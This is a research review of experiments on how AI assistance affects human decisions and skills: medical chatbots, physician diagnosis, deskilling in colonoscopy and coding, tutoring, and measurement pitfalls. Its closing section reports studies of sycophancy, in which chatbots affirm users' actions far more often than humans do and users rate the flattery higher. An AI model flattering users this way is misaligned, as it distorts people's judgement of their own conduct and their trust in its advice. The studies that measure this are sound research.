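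In decision tasks, the AI alone beat people by a wide margin, and people gained most from an AI that was better than they were. Experiments that divided the work between the human and the AI showed more augmentation and synergy, and those in which the AI explained its answers showed more augmentation. Online crowdworkers gained less than other participants. The 2024 review had found no significant effect of dividing the work, explaining the AI's answers or using crowdworkers. The newer results may reflect better systems, or they may be due to chance, since *AutoAnalysis* tests many features without correcting for their number. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

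The method is new. Language models from OpenAI searched 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. At each stage, the researchers and a model from another company, Anthropic, both checked samples of 30 papers. The Anthropic model agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. With a sample that small, nearly 10% of all the papers could still contain errors. Two AI models may also misread a paper in the same way, so larger checks by independent people would make the averages more trustworthy.

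### Feedback and explanations

People can't learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them which of its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers of the 2024 review and recorded what participants could learn during each experiment. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or being told the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 had conditions with outcome feedback, where people are told the right answer after each case.

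Berger and colleagues compared synergy with and without feedback. The intervals are 95% credible intervals.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations might work better when people also get feedback on whether the AI was right. Suppose an AI highlights the words that led it to call a hotel review fake. A moderator who never learns which reviews were fake may find every highlight convincing. With feedback, she may notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights only the hotel's name, and start overruling it in those cases.

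The evidence for this is tentative. Berger and colleagues use Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The Bayes factor for feedback in general is 2.4, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. In studies with explanations it is 21, which is strong evidence, but the 24 effect sizes behind it come from at most ten studies. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

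None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or go without it. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks or recruit more motivated people. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each feature from the original review in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes each of those features, taken alone, a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out features that nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

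Three studies that published every decision provide a little more direct evidence. Their participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as the cases contained informative signals. Most of the other studies reported only an average over the whole session, which combines people's first uncertain decisions with those they made after learning something. If people improve during the session, the average understates how well they can eventually do.

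Even if feedback works, people in many professions can't get it immediately. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and a judge who imposes cash bail never learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. For these jobs, the average result from short experiments without feedback may be closer to what happens in practice.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

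The Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested chatbots with people who have no medical training. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

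The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the internet, or to a control group. Control participants could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

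The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario and asked the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that a patient must not overlook.

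The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. With 600 responses per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4o alone was right about 22 percentage points more often than the participants, so they had plenty of room to improve.

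Several features of the trial could have affected these results. The participants weren't ill and received £2.25 whatever they answered, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient, but this was equally true of the control group. Dropouts probably don't explain the results, because similar numbers of people left each group after seeing their assignment. The scoring of conditions may have mattered more. Participants got credit for naming at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had a better chance. If control participants wrote longer lists after browsing several web pages, some of their lead would come from the scoring.

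### Where the right answers got lost

The saved conversations show that right answers were lost at two points. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with people, they named one in about 69% of cases overall (65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+), a drop of roughly 26 percentage points. People then included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points.

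The first loss has much to do with what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards a narrow answer.

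The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after receiving more details. In another two, it focused on a minor detail of the message, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording could greatly change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

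The second loss occurred when people chose among the suggestions. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 conditions suggested by a model, of which 34.0% were right. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Random picks from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. A warning to trust chatbots more or less would not have helped them identify the right ones.

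Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. From MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, they selected 236 questions about the medical conditions in the scenarios. Some models scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while their users scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard, and for naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated. A developer relying on simulated patients would have expected the chatbots to help.

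### Tests of newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now about two years old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. A model that asks better questions could reduce the first of the two losses. The second depends on whether people recognise a good suggestion, and a model might help by ranking its suggestions clearly or offering fewer wrong ones.

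*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) is relevant to the first loss. It tested 32 models that had to request clinical facts one at a time before giving a diagnosis. The models averaged 66.6% for the diagnosis itself but only 43.6% for weighing it against alternatives, which was the weakest part for every model. Newer models tended to score higher (the correlation between recency and score was 0.51), which suggests progress in gathering information. However, the models received reliable answers from a test system, while a frightened patient may not know which symptoms matter.

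The most capable newer models now match or exceed physicians on hard diagnostic tasks, but *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes the related criticism that these tasks use cases clinicians have selected and tidied up. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three sometimes understated the urgency or made major safety errors. Neither paper measures whether patients with a newer chatbot make better decisions than patients without one.

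*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, could supply part of that comparison. Participants looked up common illnesses with either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, the researchers planned to compare people's decisions with their own first guesses, with the chatbot alone and with what doctors would decide. The design therefore covers people alone, the chatbot alone and the two together, with the search engine as a realistic control.

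### Doctors with AI advice

Doctors should be better than the public at telling a model what matters and at recognising a good suggestion. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies, published between January 2020 and June 2025, in which physicians diagnosed cases with and without a language model. The studies included 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. The models improved diagnostic accuracy, but the effect was small by the usual convention (g = 0.20, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). Both residents and senior physicians gained, though the size of the benefit varied substantially.

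Most single trials would be too small to detect this gain. To detect a g of 0.20 with 80% power, a trial with one score per physician would need about 390 physicians in each group, but the 15 studies averaged 33 physicians each. Testing every physician both with and without the model reduces the number needed, but many trials would still find no significant effect even if the benefit were real. This may explain why the pooled results show a gain although, as Bean and colleagues report, a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found that a language model didn't improve physicians' clinical reasoning.

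Comparing 0.20 for physicians with 0.53 for generative AI in general doesn't reliably show that experts gain less than half as much, partly because g depends on what researchers count as one observation. Suppose an AI raises the share of right diagnoses from 70% to 74%. If the physicians' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is 0.4. If the researchers instead treat each diagnosis as an observation that is right or wrong, the standard deviation is about 46 points, and the same benefit to patients gives a g of about 0.09.

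Bean and colleagues briefly describe two further experiments that also compared doctors with the AI alone. In one, by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone outperformed both. In the other, by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and the model alone again did best. The AI's output contained useful information in both experiments, but the doctors used little of it. Correlation neglect could contribute, since a radiologist and an AI look at the same image, but so could distrust, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

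Small studies can produce more impressive results. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), seven junior physicians wrote diagnostic reports before and after seeing advice from DeepSeek. Five senior experts graded the reports without knowing who or what had produced them. The average score rose by 0.836 points on the study's scale, with a p-value of 0.016. With seven people, that is the lowest p-value the study's statistical test can give, and it is possible only if all seven improve.

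The consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the second look at the cases could also have helped. All seven physicians were seeing the cases for the second time when they had the advice, and no comparison group took a second look without it. The experts also graded whole reports, so the AI may have improved the writing as well as the diagnosis. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

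### Results from a working clinic

Most of these experiments used written cases, but a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston involved real patients with urgent primary care appointments. Before seeing the doctor, patients talked to AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, which asked about their symptoms, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 patients who used the chatbot and saw a doctor between April and November 2025.

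Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. They flagged one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. Patients rated the chatbot well for listening and explaining, although some worried about confidentiality. In 44 cases, the doctor could read the conversation before the appointment.

These results are encouraging about safety, but even with no emergency stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The results also don't measure uplift, because TechTarget describes no group of patients who saw their doctor without using the chatbot. Without AMIE, the doctors might have reached the same diagnoses, taken longer, or missed something that the summary mentioned. Randomly assigning half of the patients to talk to AMIE first would show which of these happened.

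### Why the results differ

The experiments reach different conclusions partly because they ask different things of people and compare them with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Tools without the AI | Better alone | Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, with GPT-4o | None | AI | Exam questions | Large gain |
| Bean and colleagues | Any usual source | AI | Naming a relevant condition | Loss |
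| Bean and colleagues | Any usual source | AI | Right course of action | No clear change |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No AI assistance | AI | Reading chest X-rays | No gain |
| Brodeur and colleagues | No language model | AI | Diagnosing cases | Slight gain |
| Cabrera and colleagues, birds | None | Human | Naming the species | Gain |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because both include GPT-4o. In Chang and colleagues' ChatBench dataset, people answered exam questions far better with a chatbot than alone. In the Oxford trial, people using GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions. One likely reason for the difference is that people without AI in ChatBench had only their own knowledge, while those in the Oxford trial could search the internet.

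The tasks also differed. ChatBench participants could copy a question into the chat and look for one of four answers in the reply, whereas Oxford participants had to decide which details to mention and which of several suggested conditions to believe. Giving the Oxford scenarios to another group with no tools would show how much of the contrast comes from the control condition.

The relative skill of the human and the AI has a less obvious effect on the results. A more accurate AI leaves more room for augmentation, but in the rows where the AI was better, the results range from a large gain to a loss. Being better than the AI doesn't guarantee a gain either, as with the satellite images in the study by Cabrera and colleagues. In Dane County, the risk instrument didn't clearly outperform the judge, and its recommendations didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions.

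The choice of outcome can change the conclusion even within one experiment. The Oxford chatbots made little difference to whether people chose the right course of action, but made them worse at naming the disease. For a patient at home, the course of action usually matters more, because someone who calls an ambulance for a sudden severe headache doesn't need to know what causes it.

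## How assistance changes what people can do without it

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short for an AI to much change what people can do on their own. A doctor who uses an AI every day for a year may learn from it or lose skills she no longer practises. Either change would alter the uplift measured in a later trial.

### Three scores instead of two

After people have used an AI for a while, researchers need to distinguish three scores:

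- the assisted score, which people get with the AI now
- the unaided score, which the same people get without the AI after a period of using it
- the never-user score, which they would get without the AI if they had never used it

A short trial compares the assisted score with that of a control group that has not yet come to depend on the AI, so the unaided score and the never-user score are the same. After a year, the two scores may differ, as in this hypothetical clinic.

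| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted score | 80% | 80% |
| Unaided score | 75% | 70% |
| Never-user score | 75% | 75% |
| Uplift measured in a trial | 5 points | 10 points |

If the clinic runs a new trial after a year and takes the AI away from a random half of its doctors, it will find an uplift of 80 − 70 = 10 points. The AI seems to have become twice as useful, but patients get exactly as many right diagnoses as before. The clinic is still only 80 − 75 = 5 points better off than if it had never bought the AI. In general,

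measured uplift = (assisted − never-user) + (never-user − unaided)

where the first bracket is the benefit of having adopted the AI and the second is the skill that people have lost. If the AI had instead taught the doctors something and raised their unaided score to 78%, the measured uplift would have fallen to 2 points. An AI that teaches well therefore looks less useful in later trials.

People improve with practice, so the score they would have if they had never used the AI can differ from their score before they started using it. Suppose trainees score 60% at first, and a year later they score 65% unaided if they used the AI and 70% if they didn't. Comparing the AI users' scores before and after would show a gain of 5 points, even though using the AI made their unaided score 5 points lower than it would have been.

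### Testing people after the AI is gone

To measure lost skill, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without an AI for some time, then take it away and give everyone the same test. The difference in scores between the two groups is the effect of the period of use on unaided performance. Researchers can also test everyone with the AI to measure assisted performance. In a company that already uses the AI, a holdout group that never received it can serve as the comparison.

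Repeated unaided tests are needed to show whether a drop in performance lasts. People who have just lost access to a tool may do badly because they are annoyed or out of the habit of searching for themselves, and recover within a week.

Comparing the scores people already get with and without AI doesn't show how using AI affects what they know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, stakes and timing, which could contribute to the gap.

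### Mathematics with answers or with hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) used a withdrawal test in a school. They randomly divided nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades 9 to 11 into three groups, according to Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor*. One group practised without AI. The second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to help students find the answer without giving it away. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the year's mathematics curriculum.

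According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the exam, without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group. These differences are relative, so if the control group had scored 30% both times, the GPT Base group would have scored about 44% in practice and 25% in the exam.

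Later papers differ on how much GPT Tutor reduced the harm. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* reports that the tutor largely avoided it, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, write that the tutor partly reduced it. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and either result is modest by comparison.

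Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that GPT Base caused the lower exam scores. It is weaker evidence about adults, or about people who already have a skill and stop practising it. Liu and colleagues ran similar experiments with adults online. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and then on three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, while the control group solved 74%.

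Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis but only 74% of the control group did, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, p = 0.019). A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found lower scores after AI use.

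The control group had an advantage because it had practised on 11 problems that many people in the AI group had handed to the AI, not because the AI group had forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. Some people may also have stopped trying, since their pay did not depend on their answers and they lost the AI without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped significantly more of the final problems than the control group (20% against 11%), but in the second the difference was small and not significant.

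How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group. This suggests that they were more able or motivated to begin with, although the groups' scores before the experiment didn't differ significantly.

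AI can also teach people things they remember without it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared three kinds of mathematics practice among 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. They also gained more than those who received help written by human tutors, but that difference could be due to chance. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports benefits from a chatbot instructed to run interactive homework sessions in English as a second language. In these studies the AI's task was to teach, whereas GPT Base would do the exercise if asked.

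### Learning a programming library

At work, people often have to learn while they finish a task. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

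The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the control group. The difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010) is between medium and large by the usual convention. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned by fixing its own mistakes. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

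The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted the programmers into six patterns of use. Those who asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, had average scores of 65% to 86%, depending on the pattern. Those who left the coding or troubleshooting to the AI averaged 24% to 39%. Each pattern included only two to seven people, who chose how to use the assistant themselves, so these figures can't show that asking for explanations protects learning.

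The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the researchers note that participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs required it. Goedecke, a software engineer, also criticizes the study in the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?* because the model was already old and about half of the AI group spent time retyping the AI's code by hand. The AI users who didn't retype code were 25% faster, but counting only them breaks the random assignment.

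Goedecke's strongest point is that people who learn less from each task can still learn as much overall by completing more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. In this trial, saving two minutes out of 25 would allow only about 9% more tasks. Newer coding agents may save far more time, but Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further, because people using them have even less to do.

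### Endoscopists before and after AI

The programmers were learning a new skill. It is harder to test whether experts lose a skill they already have, because the loss may take months. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

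*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which was then active on some days but not others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after.

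| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' adenoma detection rate without the AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the AI was introduced. A trial that used only the later period would have shown a gain of 2.9 points from the AI, even though doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of such systems overstate the benefit because doctors in the control condition had become used to the AI.

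The same figures could also have arisen without any loss of skill. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates would be lower, and the AI could really have added 2.9 points. This is a serious possibility because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. They also had no comparison centres without AI, so they could not check whether detection rates fell everywhere that winter.

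*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues. The review lists time trends, season and changes in patients as other possible explanations for the study's result. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two coauthors call the study hypothesis-generating.

A later study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how many found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

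| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the periods before and after they had the AI. But the interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a drop of roughly 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones had gained more than a year of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

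Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, which could explain why the two studies' results differ. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to the AI's help and recover once it is gone. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI for a period, so it remains unclear whether experienced doctors lose skill.

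### Whether a lost skill matters

People who have calculators rarely need long division. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less can give more attention to others, such as examining the whole bowel surface or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if doctors can't cope when the AI is unavailable, working poorly or misleading. Goedecke makes a similar but blunter argument about programmers, saying that employers pay them to deliver working software, not to learn.

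Outages alone are a weak reason to avoid AI assistance. In the invented clinic, doctors score 80% with the AI and 70% without it, compared with 75% if they had never used it. If the AI is unavailable 1% of the time, the lost skill lowers average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The AI would have to be unavailable more than half the time for the clinic to have been better off never buying it. But the harm is concentrated on the days when the AI is unavailable. On such a day, a hospital that makes 200 diagnoses would make 10 more mistakes than if its doctors had kept their skills, and the same outage could affect every hospital that relies on the service.

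Unusual cases are a bigger problem because they occur while the AI is working normally. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that AI is less helpful for detecting serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they had AI. A doctor who waits for the AI's marks may miss a growth that the AI doesn't detect, even though she would once have found it.

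The most serious objection is that people need their own skill to catch the AI's errors, so losing that skill lowers the assisted score as well. Suppose the AI alone gets 780 of the clinic's 1,000 cases right. At first, the doctors correct 60 of its mistakes and wrongly overrule it 40 times, which gives 800 right decisions. A year later, they still wrongly overrule it 40 times but correct only 35 mistakes, which gives 775.

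| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with AI | 800 | 775 |
| Doctors without AI | 750 | 700 |
| Measured uplift | 50 | 75 |

The doctors now do worse than the AI alone and worse than they did with it a year earlier, but a new trial would show a larger uplift than before.

We don't know how often people miss an AI's mistakes because they lack the skill to catch them. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in scores on questions about finding errors, but they didn't test whether people with lower scores let more of the AI's mistakes through. A more accurate AI would also leave fewer mistakes to catch. The argument that lost skill doesn't matter is therefore most convincing where the AI is reliable and a mistake does little harm or is easy to spot, and least convincing for beginners, who may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's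 publication, that people who use AI as a "crutch" may not build the skills they need to use it well.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. If the invented clinic switched it off for 5% of cases, it would lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy on those cases, or 0.25 points overall. Preventing the decline from 800 to 775 right decisions would save 2.5 points. Nobody yet knows how much practice is needed to preserve a skill. The clinic could avoid the small loss of accuracy for patients by using simulated cases for practice.

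## Why harmful assistance goes unnoticed without measurement

A clinic that never switches its AI off has no unaided decisions to compare with the assisted ones, so it may not know whether the AI helps its doctors, even if it knows exactly how often they are right.

### The same score with opposite effects

Suppose doctors using an AI get 85% of diagnoses right. The uplift is +5 percentage points if they would get 80% right alone, and −5 if they would get 90% right alone. In both cases, the clinic's records show 850 right diagnoses and 150 wrong ones in every 1,000.

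A million more assisted cases would make the 85% figure more precise, but they wouldn't show how often the doctors would have been right alone. From this figure, the clinic can conclude only that the uplift is between −15 points, if the doctors would always have been right without the AI, and +85 points, if they would always have been wrong.

Investigating individual mistakes doesn't help much. If the uplift is −5, at least 50 of the 150 wrong diagnoses would have been right without the AI, but they look like all the others. Reviewers can tell that the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis and the doctor accepted it, but not whether she would have made the same mistake alone, unless she wrote down her own answer first.

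The doctor is unlikely to notice either. She adopts the AI's answer because she thinks it is better than hers, so switching to a wrong answer feels the same to her as switching to a right one. She finds out only if somebody later establishes the correct diagnosis and tells her, and by then she may have forgotten what she first thought.

Records from before the AI was introduced provide some comparison, but patients, staff and equipment also change over time. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, the mix of patients may have changed.

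### A gain on average and a loss for some

Even a clinic that measures uplift can miss harm if it looks only at the average. Suppose an AI was trained mostly on adults' records, and a fifth of the clinic's patients are children, whose illnesses the doctors there usually recognise.

| Patients | Share of cases | Right without AI | Right with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80% | 75% | 80% | +5 |
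| Children | 20% | 95% | 85% | −10 |
| All | 100% | 79% | 81% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2 |

The AI raises scores by 2 points on average, but switching it off for children would increase that gain to 4 points. A clinic that had only the assisted scores would mistakenly look for the problem in adult cases, because its doctors do better on children (85%) than on adults (80%).

### Accuracy, agreement and adoption

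Without a comparison, an organisation has to judge an AI by figures that are easier to collect, and many of these can improve while decisions get worse. Suppose doctors who get 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right on their own receive a new version of their AI. The new version avoids 50 of the old one's errors, but the doctors would have avoided all 50 anyway. It also explains its answers more confidently, so the doctors follow it more often when they disagree with it.

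| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone right | 750 | 800 |
| Cases where only the AI is right | 130 | 130 |
| Cases where only the doctors are right | 180 | 130 |
| Right switches | 65 | 110 |
| Wrong switches | 36 | 117 |
| Final decisions that agree with the AI | 791 | 967 |
| Right final decisions | 829 | 793 |
| Uplift per 1,000 cases | +29 | −7 |

In the new version, the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, and doctors' agreement with it rises from 79% to 97%. A supplier could truthfully advertise both figures, even though the doctors make 36 fewer correct decisions than with the old version and 7 fewer than they would alone.

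Adoption is no better a measure, because people may use an AI to save effort or because their employer expects it. Higher adoption also increases the AI's total effect, whether good or bad. Doctors would make about 3.5 fewer right decisions per 1,000 if they consulted the new version on a random half of their cases, and 7 fewer if they consulted it on every case.

### Advice that people follow

People can also act on an AI's advice in large numbers without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of them, the chatbot gave advice about the person's health, career or relationships. In the ninth, the control, people talked with it about their hobbies.

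Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Even for the most severe problems, the figure was 62%. People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better, and their well-being improved more than that of people who hadn't followed it.

In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same advantage over those who didn't. Well-being at follow-up, measured by a score that combined ten questionnaires, was practically the same whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby (a difference of −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group. Without the control group for comparison, a company could easily conclude that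 its chatbot gives helpful advice.

People who follow advice may be more ready to change something in their lives, and would have felt better anyway. They may also be more inclined to say what researchers seem to want to hear, since nobody checked whether they had followed the advice.

The trial found no lasting harm, but well-being differs from decision quality. Someone can be right to leave a job and still feel no better three weeks later. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies, which 22 of the participants would otherwise have seen. The results therefore provide little evidence about unfiltered chatbots, or about people in a crisis who talk to one for months.

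The control, a conversation about hobbies, may itself cheer people up, so the trial can't show whether talking to the chatbot about a problem is better than not talking to it at all. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after chatbot conversations than after writing a journal, especially when the topic was negative. It did not establish whether the effect lasts.

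### Answers that people like

Satisfaction is a poor guide to decision quality if people prefer an adviser who tells them they are right. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot. Some got a version that affirmed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and others got a version that did not affirm it.

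People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer comparing the two versions by user ratings would have chosen the flattering one.

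The later version of the study, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

We can be less sure that flattery worsened participants' judgement of their own conflicts. In another experiment, people read invented disputes in which most human judges had found the user at fault, and the flattering answer moved them away from that verdict. But in the live conversations, nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. That experiment also compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show what people would have decided without AI.

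An experiment whose task has a correct answer avoids the first of these problems. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who got examples from a GPT model with its default behaviour. When an AI supplies examples to suit a user's guess, she gets no reason to doubt the guess and becomes more confident on very little evidence. That would make her own report of how much the AI helped especially unreliable.

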